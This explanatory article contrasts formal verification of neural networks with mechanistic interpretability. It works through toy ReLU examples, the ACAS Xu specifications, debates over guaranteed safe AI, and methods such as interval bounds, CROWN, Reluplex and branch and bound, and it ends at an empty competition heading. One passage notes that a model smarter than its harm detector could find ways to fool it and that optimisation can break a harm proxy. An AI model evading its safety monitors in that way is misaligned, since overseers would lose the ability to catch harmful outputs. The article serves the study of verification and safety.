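# What a formal proof of a neural network's behaviour requires, and how it differs from understanding the network's internals

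## Two different goals: proving what a network does and finding out how it does it

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network's outputs have a stated property for every input in a given set. Mechanistic interpretability means working out the algorithm by which the network produces those outputs. Both start from a trained network whose parameters can all be inspected, and both are hard because no programmer wrote the algorithm. Developers design a training process that sets the parameters, and in almost all cases nobody knows what algorithm those parameters implement.

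Verification produces a theorem, which may hold even if nobody can explain why, while interpretability produces an explanation, which may teach a great deal and still be slightly false. An explanation can still help with a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues reverse-engineered small networks and used what they learned to write shorter proofs of the networks' accuracy. Whether this can work for large networks depends on the size of the gap between explaining a network and proving what it does, and there is some gap even for a network with a single neuron.

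### What a network computes

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list of numbers. Its weights, which are also numbers, determine which function it is. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on example data are good. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the network is as precisely defined as f(x) = 3x + 2, though a large one takes billions of weights to write down.

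Networks compute in layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could do no more than one layer, because multiplying by one table of weights and then another is the same as multiplying by a single table. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Each sum together with its ReLU is a neuron, and the output is the neuron's activation.

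Here is a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

ReLU(x − y) + y.

The network has one ReLU neuron, with weight 1 on x and weight −1 on y. A skip connection also adds y directly to the output. When x = 0.8 and y = 0.3, the neuron's activation is 0.5 and the output is 0.8. Swapping the two inputs changes the activation to 0 but leaves the output at 0.8.

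A network that chooses among several answers usually outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each one. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities, and the network's choice is the answer with the largest logit. The claim that an image classifier always recognises a certain stop sign therefore means that its logit for "stop sign" is always larger than all the others.

Most language models are transformers, whose layout Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe in a form suited to studying the internals. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and as many as tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then go through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from the vectors of some tokens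 to the vectors of others, and then an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron), which consists of ordinary neurons and treats each token separately. Neither layer overwrites the vectors. Each adds its result to them, so that the vector at any depth is the sum of the original one and everything that earlier layers have contributed. This running sum is the residual stream. If H stands for the vectors of all the tokens, then in the notation of Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, one block computes

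H′ = H + Attn(H), and then H′ + MLP(H′).

A final multiplication turns the last vector into logits, one for each possible next token. The skip connection in the two-input network is a smaller version of the same mechanism. It carries y forward, and the neuron adds to it.

### Proof and testing

An ordinary mathematical proof has to persuade mathematicians. Harrison's *Formal Proof* describes a formal proof as one written in an artificial language that permits only certain fixed kinds of step, so that a mechanical procedure can confirm its correctness. Hales's article of the same title, from the same 2008 journal issue, adds that the inferences must go all the way back to the axioms, with no appeal to intuition even where a trained mathematician could routinely fill the gap. Such a proof is long and tedious to read, but nobody has to trust the judgement of the person or program that found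 it.

We can show that the two-input network's output never exceeds 1 by considering two cases. If x is at least y, the activation is x − y and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is less than y, the activation is 0 and the output is y, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many pairs of inputs. Writing out each piece of arithmetic as a separate permitted step would make this argument a formal proof.

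Programs that search for such proofs, called verifiers, work on a standard form of the problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes it as follows. The verifier receives a network, a condition on the inputs and a condition that describes *unsafe* outputs, and must determine whether any input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. The property holds exactly when no such input exists. For the small network, the input condition is that x and y lie between 0 and 1, and the unsafe outputs are those above 1.

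Testing, unlike a proof, checks only the inputs that are tried. If a network passes on a thousand inputs drawn independently at random, its failure rate on inputs drawn the same way is very likely below about 0.3%. But these tests don't show that there are no failures, and they give little protection against an adversary who searches for one.

Testing amounts to proof only when it covers every input. Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to pick out the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. That makes 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and Jason Gross told Filan in the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that running all of them takes a minute or so. But every additional number in the list multiplies the work by 64. Gross estimated that lists of twenty would take something like the computation used to train GPT-4. Even the small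 two-input network has too many inputs to test them all. If x and y are ordinary single-precision computer numbers, each has about a billion possible values, which makes more than 10¹⁸ pairs.

### What mechanistic interpretability looks for

Elhage and colleagues compare their work to recovering a program's readable source code from the compiled version that the machine runs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network in practical terms, as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or do something else useful with it, such as control it more precisely.

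The search usually begins with features, which are patterns of activation that stand for something recognisable, such as a curve in an image or the mention of a city. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a short list of active features. A circuit is a larger unit, made up of the components and connections that researchers believe drive a particular behaviour. They hope to read off an algorithm from the circuit, though it may not be one that a person would have chosen. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that had learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, with Fourier transforms. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

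An explanation of this kind starts as a hypothesis, and researchers usually test it by interfering with the network. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over some data, and observe how the output changes. Zeroing the neuron in the two-input network leaves an output of y, which is correct when y is the larger input and wrong when x is. Fixing the neuron at its average (1/6, if x and y are random and uniform) leaves y + 1/6, which no longer depends on x. Both results fit the idea that the neuron supplies the amount by which x exceeds y.

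Other interventions swap activations instead of deleting them. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model completes "the capital of France is". Researchers insert activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and look for the ones that change the answer from Paris to Rome.

Ablation can also show that a component hardly matters. Gross and colleagues concluded that attention in their transformers depended on the input numbers and not on their order. When they zeroed the part of the attention computation that depends on position, average accuracy across 151 networks went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

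All of this evidence comes from particular inputs, so like any test, it can miss failures. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which a circuit matched the full model well on average over a task but poorly on individual examples. Hadad and colleagues found that circuits in image networks, chosen because they agreed with the full network on sampled inputs, could stop agreeing after a tiny change to the input.

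### An explanation and a property of the same network

The natural explanation of the two-input network is that it computes the larger of its inputs, max(x, y). The property proved above is that its output never exceeds 1. These are different statements, although the proof relied on the explanation. Many other networks have the same property but compute something else, such as the smaller input or a constant 0.5. A proof of the property therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The explanation does imply the property, but only because the inputs never exceed 1, and only if the explanation is exactly true.

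Trained weights are seldom so tidy. Suppose that training had left the weight on x at 1.01 instead of 1. The output is then

ReLU(1.01x − y) + y = max(1.01x, y).

Someone who studied this network would probably still report that it computes the larger input, which is nearly right. For x = 0.8 and y = 0.3, the output is 0.808. Ablating with zero gives the same result as before. But the property is now false, because the output for x = 1 and y = 0 is 1.01.

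Testing could easily miss this. The output exceeds 1 only when x is above 1/1.01, or about 0.990, which happens for slightly less than 1% of uniformly random inputs. A hundred such tests would find nothing wrong about 37% of the time.

The explanation still needs a bound on its error before it can support a proof, and here one is easy to find. The true output, max(1.01x, y), is never below max(x, y) and never above it by more than 0.01x, which is at most 0.01. Since max(x, y) is at most 1, the output is at most 1.01. This is a theorem about the altered network, and its proof relies mostly on the explanation. The bound has to be on the largest deviation. Over uniformly random inputs the average deviation is only about 0.0033, and using that average in the argument would give a false limit of 1.0033, which the network exceeds at x = 1.

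Gross described the general pattern to Filan roughly as a theorem that bounds the gap between what someone claims about a model's behaviour and what the model does. Ladner and Althoff have recently applied a version of this pattern to language models. They study the stand-in networks, such as sparse autoencoders, from which researchers read off features. Researchers usually check these networks only by experiment. Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in δ-equivalent to the part of the model it replaces if, for every input in a given set, each number in its output is within δ of the corresponding number in the original part's output. In these terms, max(x, y) is a stand-in for the altered network, with δ = 0.01.

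Real stand-ins can be much less accurate. Sharkey and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The model then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

Such errors can also be hard to trace. In the altered network the discrepancy comes from one visible weight, but in a large network it may come from parts that nobody has examined. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center, which has funded work on both proofs and alternatives to them, discusses an example from an image model. One neuron detects curves and feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. A person explaining this circuit can reasonably assume that no third neuron cancels the signal on the way, unless somebody points one out. A proof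 about the later neuron must either show that no such neuron exists or allow for the worst effect one could have.

An interpretability researcher wants to find the algorithm a network uses, and can accept a small unexplained remainder as long as the account predicts well and holds up under interventions. A proof requires a statement about the network's outputs that has no exceptions, but it doesn't require knowing the algorithm. Anyone who wants to build a proof from an explanation therefore has to put a bound on the unexplained remainder.

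## Stating the claim: which inputs, which property, which network

A verifier checks exactly the statement its user writes down, called the specification, and even a valid proof does not correct a mistake in that statement. The specification must specify which network it is about, which inputs it covers, what must be true of the outputs, and whether that must hold for every input or only on average.

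"Which network" means one particular list of weights. Even brief retraining produces a different function, and theorems about the old weights don't carry over to it. The specification must also define the network as either an ideal function on real numbers or a program that rounds, because the difference matters when others check the proof.

### A specification for collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 MB. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for a prototype of these networks and tried to prove them.

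Each network takes five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder); the angle θ to the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading; the intruder's heading ψ, measured from the same direction; and the two aircraft's speeds, v_own and v_int. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second, and angles in radians from −π to π. The network returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (carry on), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advice with the lowest score is chosen. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

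In words, the third property is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". The inputs are all combinations with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,
ψ ≥ 3.10,
v_own ≥ 980,
v_int ≥ 960,

and for every one of them the scores y must satisfy

min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right) < y_clear.

Katz and colleagues proved this for 42 of the networks. Their specification leaves out the other three, which run when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least 60 seconds.

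The theorem is true, but its inequalities are narrower than most people would guess from the English sentence alone. Aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds approach each other at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so at 1,800 feet they are less than a second apart. The theorem does not cover an intruder at 1,900 feet, or one flying at 900 feet per second. It also permits any turn, including one the wrong way. The condition ψ ≥ 3.10 allows headings up to 2.4 degrees from exactly opposite, but only on one side, because the same deviation on the other side gives a ψ just above −π.

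A specification can also be too strict. Under the second property, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 of the 36 networks to which the property applied. This behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when that was a turn. The eighth property failed too, but that violation exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. The plan was to retrain that network, which would mean redoing its proofs about intruders directly ahead. In both cases the verifier returned an input that violated the property, and people had to decide whether to change the network or the property.

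### Small neighbourhoods and averages

No short list of inequalities picks out the photographs that show a stop sign. For image classifiers, researchers therefore usually start from a photograph x that somebody has already labelled and require the same answer for everything close to it. This is local robustness:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x).

Here class(x) is the answer with the largest logit, and ‖x′ − x‖ is often the largest change to any single number in the input. Verifiers can prove such claims in several ways that don't require knowledge of the network's algorithm. Katz and colleagues checked the property on one ACAS Xu network, where the class is the advice with the lowest score. For one input, the advice stayed the same under all changes of up to 0.025, but not under all changes of up to 0.05. For another, it stayed the same under all changes of up to 0.1.

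A classifier that picks the larger of two numbers by using them as its logits is robust at (0.8, 0.3) for any ε below 0.25. At (0.51, 0.50) it is robust only for ε below 0.005, even though it never makes a mistake. A classifier that always answers "the first" is robust at every input but wrong half the time. Local robustness therefore concerns whether the answer stays the same near x, and it is connected to correctness only through the label on x.

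A proof of local robustness also covers very little of the input space. Proofs around a thousand test photographs don't cover the next photograph unless it is almost identical to one of them. Local robustness can't hold at every point either, because if a classifier's answer changes anywhere, inputs next to the boundary where it changes fail the test. Katz and colleagues define a global version that avoids this problem by limiting how much the classifier's scores, rather than its choice, may differ between any two nearby inputs. They could prove it only for small networks.

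A claim about average performance covers the whole input set at once. Gross and colleagues write it as

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b, with (l, t) drawn from D.

M is the network, t is an input, l is the correct answer for t, and D is the probability distribution from which the pairs (t, l) are drawn. The function f scores each output, and b is the bound to be proved. If f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the theorem is a lower bound on accuracy. Any exactly defined score would work, but the proofs use accuracy, with every input equally likely.

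Average accuracy does not show which inputs a network fails on. In the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, the part that copies a number to the output reliably favours the right one only for numbers above about 6.6. Lists containing only numbers from 0 to 6 account for 7⁴ = 2,401 of the 16.8 million inputs, or 0.014%. A network that got all of them wrong could still have a proved accuracy of 99.98%, yet it would fail every time for someone who used only those numbers.

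One remedy is to change D. Gross described to Filan how these proofs divide the inputs into cases, prove a worst-case score bᵢ for each, and combine the scores using the probability pᵢ of each case:

b = p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + …

Moving probability towards the dangerous cases changes the pᵢ but not the method of proof. Suppose the proof guarantees perfect answers except on the lists of small numbers, where it guarantees nothing. Giving those lists half the probability lowers the bound from 0.9998 to 0.5. Proving that no input fails would require every bᵢ to be 1. Gross warned that such changes might make the bounds much worse. Another remedy is to keep D and change f, so that a disaster counts as much as a million ordinary mistakes. But either remedy gives extra weight only to the kinds of disaster that someone has foreseen.

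### Harm has no formula

All of these properties concern the network's outputs, but whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on what happens after somebody follows it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes safety guarantees with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification (a narrower use of "specification" than the one here) defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that holds relative to the world model.

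For a simple machine this can be done in full. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, consider a car that a network N steers along a straight road in a crosswind. The network reads the car's sideways position now, x₀, and one step earlier, x₁, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. Its specification is

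if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |N(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

In other words, the network must steer back by roughly the car's present offset plus its latest drift. A separate proof about the car, not the network, shows that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road forever, as long as the wind never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Here "safe" means "on the road", and the limits on wind and sensor error are part of the world model.

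Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. The world model would need to contain a great many facts about people and their circumstances. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable proxy for harm may track it well in ordinary use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for the proxy.

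Errors in the world model also add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since somebody must now show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why. The talk's main example is a suggestion by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro about machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

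Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 may be perfectly reliable without predicting the temperature. Another critic had argued that only a molecular simulation of a whole body could show whether a virus is dangerous. Ammann replies that showing that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the wider defence system built around it is beyond current capabilities. Omohundro, commenting below the post, says that the DNA proposal was more modest still. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine cannot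 make anything else.

Both replies make the property easier to prove by replacing "harmless" with something narrower. Omohundro's version leaves the biological judgments to the board. Ammann's covers viral infection but not, for example, a sequence that codes for a toxin. Hatfield-Dodds is right that the hard question has moved, but the move helps because outsiders can inspect and debate a list of sequences, which they can't do with a network's weights.

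Ammann also concedes that natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety, and that chatbots are a poor fit for the approach. Electrical grids and supply chains suit it better. In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates have such closed, well-understood domains in mind when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. This is a fair criticism of the case for the programme, though not of any particular theorem. The work of Daggitt and colleagues supports the narrower claim that guarantees are feasible in well-understood domains. Besides the car, they proved that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely, and both are control problems with equations that people can write down.

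### A second network as the specification

When nobody can write a property down, a network can learn it from examples. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete account of everything people might want. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula in which some terms, such as "a person is injured", are defined by neural networks. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from ARC (the Alignment Research Center), similarly starts with a detector that marks catastrophic outputs.

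Let C be such a detector, with C(y) = 1 if it flags output y as harmful and 0 otherwise. The property to prove about a network M is then

for all x in the input set, C(M(x)) = 0.

This is an ordinary specification, because C has fixed weights and the combination of M and C is just a larger network. A proof would show that M never produces an output that C flags. It would not show that M never produces a harmful one. For inputs drawn from any distribution,

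P(harm) ≤ P(C flags the output) + P(harm that C misses).

The proof makes the first term zero but does not change the second. Developers cannot simply take the second term from tests of C on other material, because it depends on the outputs that M produces. Training M until C stops flagging it removes the harmful outputs that C recognises but may leave the others. ARC makes the same point about a model smarter than its detector, saying that the model could find ways to fool the detector.

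If C flags even one harmless output that M can produce, the claim is false, so it can't be proved. Developers can retrain C to remove the false alarm, but this changes the specification, and the new C may miss harmful outputs that the old one caught.

More data does not always show which C is the right one. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that when a system learns people's preferences as a reward function (a formula that scores outcomes), even unlimited data from most sources fits several functions equally well. A proof that a network scores well on one of them may not hold for the others. Trusting a theorem about C(M(x)) therefore requires separate evidence that C is the right one, either from testing C on the kind of outputs M produces or from understanding how C computes its output.

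## Proving bounds without knowing the algorithm

Given a specification, a verifier can try to prove it from the weights alone, without knowing what algorithm the network uses. It calculates bounds on each neuron's output, layer by layer. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases.

The two-input network ReLU(x − y) + y is small enough to show every step of a proof that its output never exceeds 1. The verifier is given only the formula and the input ranges, not the fact that the network computes max(x, y).

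### Intervals, lines and cases

Interval propagation, the method that requires the least computation, replaces every number with a range. Since x and y lie between 0 and 1, x − y lies between −1 and 1. The ReLU turns that into a range from 0 to 1. Adding y gives a range from 0 to 2 for the output.

So the output is at most 2, which is true but too weak. The output could reach 2 only if the neuron's activation were 1, which requires y = 0, and the y added afterwards were 1. The calculation allows both at once because it uses only the activation's range, 0 to 1, and ignores how the activation depends on y.

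Linear bounds keep track of that dependence. The verifier limits the activation by a linear expression in the inputs instead of a fixed number. No straight line equals the ReLU, which bends at zero, but a straight line can lie above it. For z between −1 and 1,

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2.

Putting x − y in place of z gives

output ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 + y = (x + y + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

Half of the y has now cancelled. The bound is worst at x = y = 1, where z and the true activation are both 0 but the line allows 0.5.

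The same construction works for any neuron whose input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the line through the ReLU's two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). The activation is also at least 0 and at least z. These three lines enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU's whole graph, along with points the neuron can never reach. Such a simplified region is called a relaxation. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that no smaller convex region contains the graph. Choosing different lines therefore can't produce a tighter relaxation as long as the verifier handles one neuron at a time and uses only that neuron's range.

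If l is at least 0, the ReLU leaves z unchanged, and if u is at most 0, the activation is always 0. Verifiers treat these stable neurons exactly. Only unstable neurons, where l is below 0 and u is above 0, need the triangle relaxation.

The neuron in the example is unstable, and the remaining error disappears when the verifier splits it into two cases. When x − y is at least 0, the output is x − y + y = x, and otherwise it is y, so the limit is exactly 1. The proof by hand uses the same two cases, but the verifier chooses them because the neuron is unstable, without identifying that the network computes a maximum. The verifier also needs the linear expressions, because intervals alone would still give 1 + 1 = 2 in the first case.

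The procedure also works on the network whose weight on x is 1.01. The two cases give the exact limit of 1.01 without anyone having to notice that the network nearly computes a maximum or to bound how far its output is from the maximum.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Halving both ranges divides the square of possible inputs into four smaller squares. In two of them the sign of x − y is fixed, so the bound is exact. The square nearest the origin gives a bound of 0.75. The square with both inputs above 0.5 gives 1.25, and cutting it into four again gives 1.125. Each round halves the excess over 1, so six rounds are enough to prove that the output is at most 1.01. Splitting the neuron proved that the output is at most 1 with only two cases, but no number of rounds of splitting the inputs can prove this, because one square always contains the corner x = y = 1, where the neuron is unstable.

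### More than one layer

Feeding the output into a second copy of the same network produces the largest of three numbers:

m = ReLU(x − y) + y,
output = ReLU(m − w) + w.

Intervals now give a limit of 3. Linear bounds do better, though the calculation takes more steps. From the first layer, m is at most (x + y + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. The second neuron's input, m − w, therefore lies between −1 and 1.5, and the formula for the upper line gives 0.6(m − w + 1). Adding w,

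output ≤ 0.6m + 0.4w + 0.6.

Replacing m with its own upper bound leaves only the inputs:

output ≤ 0.3x + 0.3y + 0.4w + 0.9 ≤ 1.9.

CROWN, a method from 2018, works backwards from the output of a network with many layers, replacing each neuron with a linear bound until only the inputs remain. To bound the output from above, it uses the upper bound for a neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower bound for one with a negative coefficient, because raising the first or lowering the second would raise the output.

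The lower line can be any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below the ReLU. The best slope depends on the property being proved. Suppose x is at least 0.5 and we want to prove that the two-input network's output is also at least 0.5. With slope 0, the lower bound on the output is y, which can be 0, so the proof fails. Slope 1 gives a lower bound of x, which is enough because x is at least 0.5. CROWN's successor, α-CROWN, improves the bound by repeatedly adjusting the slopes in small steps using gradient ascent.

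It also narrows the ranges of the neurons in between, which can make the final bound much tighter. In the three-number network, a verifier that first proved that m is at most 1 would get a final bound of 1.5 instead of 1.9.

Other tools describe sets of values with zonotopes, in which several quantities can share the same unknowns. If x = 0.5 + 0.5a and y = 0.5 + 0.5b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1, then x − y = 0.5a − 0.5b. The unknown b appears in both y and x − y, so part of it cancels when the network adds them. The usual zonotope treatment of a ReLU also gives 1.5 for the two-input network. CORA, which Ladner and Althoff apply to language models, works this way.

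Intervals, linear bounds and zonotopes are sound in exact arithmetic because each step may add impossible behaviours but never drops a possible one, so any property proved this way is true. They are not complete, because the bounds can be too loose to settle a property. For example, if the upper bound on the output is 1.5, the output may or may not stay below 1, so the verifier returns "unknown".

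### Exact answers from solvers

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bound propagation from approaches that turn the whole question into constraints for a solver. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues ran on the collision-avoidance networks, takes the second approach, as does the later tool Marabou.

If s is a neuron's input and a its activation, the exact constraint is a choice between two alternatives:

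s ≤ 0 and a = 0, or s ≥ 0 and a = s.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver handles such combinations of logic and arithmetic. It takes the constraints for every neuron and the negation of the property, such as "output > 1", and searches for numbers that satisfy them all. If no such numbers exist, the property holds.

A mixed-integer solver handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here each neuron gets an extra variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

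a ≥ 0, a ≥ s, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ s − l(1 − δ).

The activation must be 0 when δ = 0 and s when δ = 1. For the two-input network, s = x − y, l = −1 and u = 1, and the largest value of a + y the solver can find is exactly 1.

Gokavarapu proves that this encoding is exact and that allowing fractional values of δ gives the triangle again. With δ = 0.5 and x = y = 1, the constraints permit an activation of 0.5, and the bound returns to 1.5. Requiring δ to be a whole number therefore accounts for all the difference between the loose bound and the exact one, and for nearly all the extra work.

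Reluplex is designed to avoid that work. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by temporarily allowing a mismatch between a neuron's input and activation, then repairing it. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after five such repairs. Katz and colleagues compared it with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the collision-avoidance networks, with a four-hour limit on each problem. The SMT solver Z3 solved none of them. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, solved three in about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest.

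### Branch and bound

Most of the leading verifiers now combine quickly computed bounds with case splitting, a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole input set and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise, it looks for a counterexample, an input that violates the property, usually by following the network's gradients towards a bad output. If it finds none, it splits the problem on an unstable neuron or an input range and repeats the procedure on each part.

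The property is proved once the bounds have ruled out a violation in every case. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) explains that this is sound because the cases together cover everything the network can do, so any violation would have to appear in at least one of them.

The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, and the β to a second set of adjustable numbers that incorporate the condition defining a case, such as x − y ≥ 0, into the linear bounds. The tool runs much of this arithmetic on a graphics processor.

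Splitting one neuron narrows the ranges of others, so the verifier rarely has to split them all. Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex often had to split only about 10% of the neurons before all the others were stable.

Whether to split inputs or neurons depends mainly on the number of inputs. Each collision-avoidance network has five inputs, and splitting their ranges works well. A network that takes small colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving every range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

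Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if the verifier can keep splitting neurons. Once every neuron's case is fixed, only linear constraints remain, and linear programming solves those exactly. PyRAT's developers describe their verifier as complete for ReLU networks, given enough time, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

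| Method | Limit for two inputs | Limit for three inputs | Sound | Complete for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 3 | yes | no |
| Linear bounds | 1.5 | 1.9 | yes | no |
| SMT or mixed-integer solver | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Linear bounds with neuron splitting | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

The last two columns describe the methods in exact arithmetic. Most tools round their numbers, and their code can contain bugs, so a verifier can still give a wrong answer. Some tools are unsound by design. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports a property as proved if the extremes it finds don't violate that property. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

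### Why exact verification is hard

The three-number network has two unstable neurons and therefore four cases. Each further unstable neuron doubles the number of possible cases, so a network with n unstable neurons has up to 2ⁿ. A collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

No algorithm is likely to avoid this growth for every network, because Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a linear property is NP-complete. The easy half of the proof is showing that the problem is in NP, since anyone can check a proposed violating input quickly by running the network on it.

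The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "p or q or not r". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues build the formula out of ReLUs. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

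is 1 when at least one of the three alternatives is true and 0 when all of them are false. "Not q" becomes 1 − q. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n exactly when all the clauses hold. A few more ReLUs exclude inputs that aren't close to 0 or 1, and the proof allows for the small deviations that remain. Asking whether the sum can reach n, or come close enough to it, is then the same as asking whether the formula has a solution.

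A verifier that quickly settled every question about ReLU networks would therefore quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do this.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and many practical questions are far easier. For the property about an intruder directly ahead, Reluplex needed 52,080 splits for 42 networks, or about 1,240 each. Even networks built from logical formulas can be manageable. In the 2026 verification competition, four of the tools settled all 100 networks in a benchmark made from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. These results don't show how hard another network will be to verify, and nobody has a reliable way to tell from its size alone.

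### What softmax and attention add

A ReLU has two straight pieces. The attention layers of a transformer have none. In the notation of George and colleagues, such a layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V.

The tables Q, K and V come from multiplying the tokens' vectors by weights, and d is the length of each row of Q and K. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, and M blocks the pairs that the model must ignore. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and these numbers determine how much of each row of V the token receives.

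An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, but attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, because Q, K and V all depend on the input. Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds on these products. For example, if q lies between −1 and 1, the interval for q × q also runs from −1 to 1, although a square is never negative.

Bounding each softmax weight separately also loses the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Suppose a token attends to two others, with scores anywhere between −1 and 1. Each attention weight then lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens carry the value 1, the weighted sum is exactly 1, but the separate intervals allow anything from about 0.24 to 1.76.

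Linear bounds recover some of the precision that intervals lose, but splitting no longer recovers the rest. Softmax contains the exponential function, which is curved on every range, however short. A straight line above it on the range from 0 to 1 is off by as much as 0.21. Halving the range reduces the largest error to 0.07, and further cuts reduce it more, but never to zero. A verifier can eventually prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may keep splitting forever on one that only just holds, as with the squares around the corner x = y = 1.

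### Results from the 2026 competition

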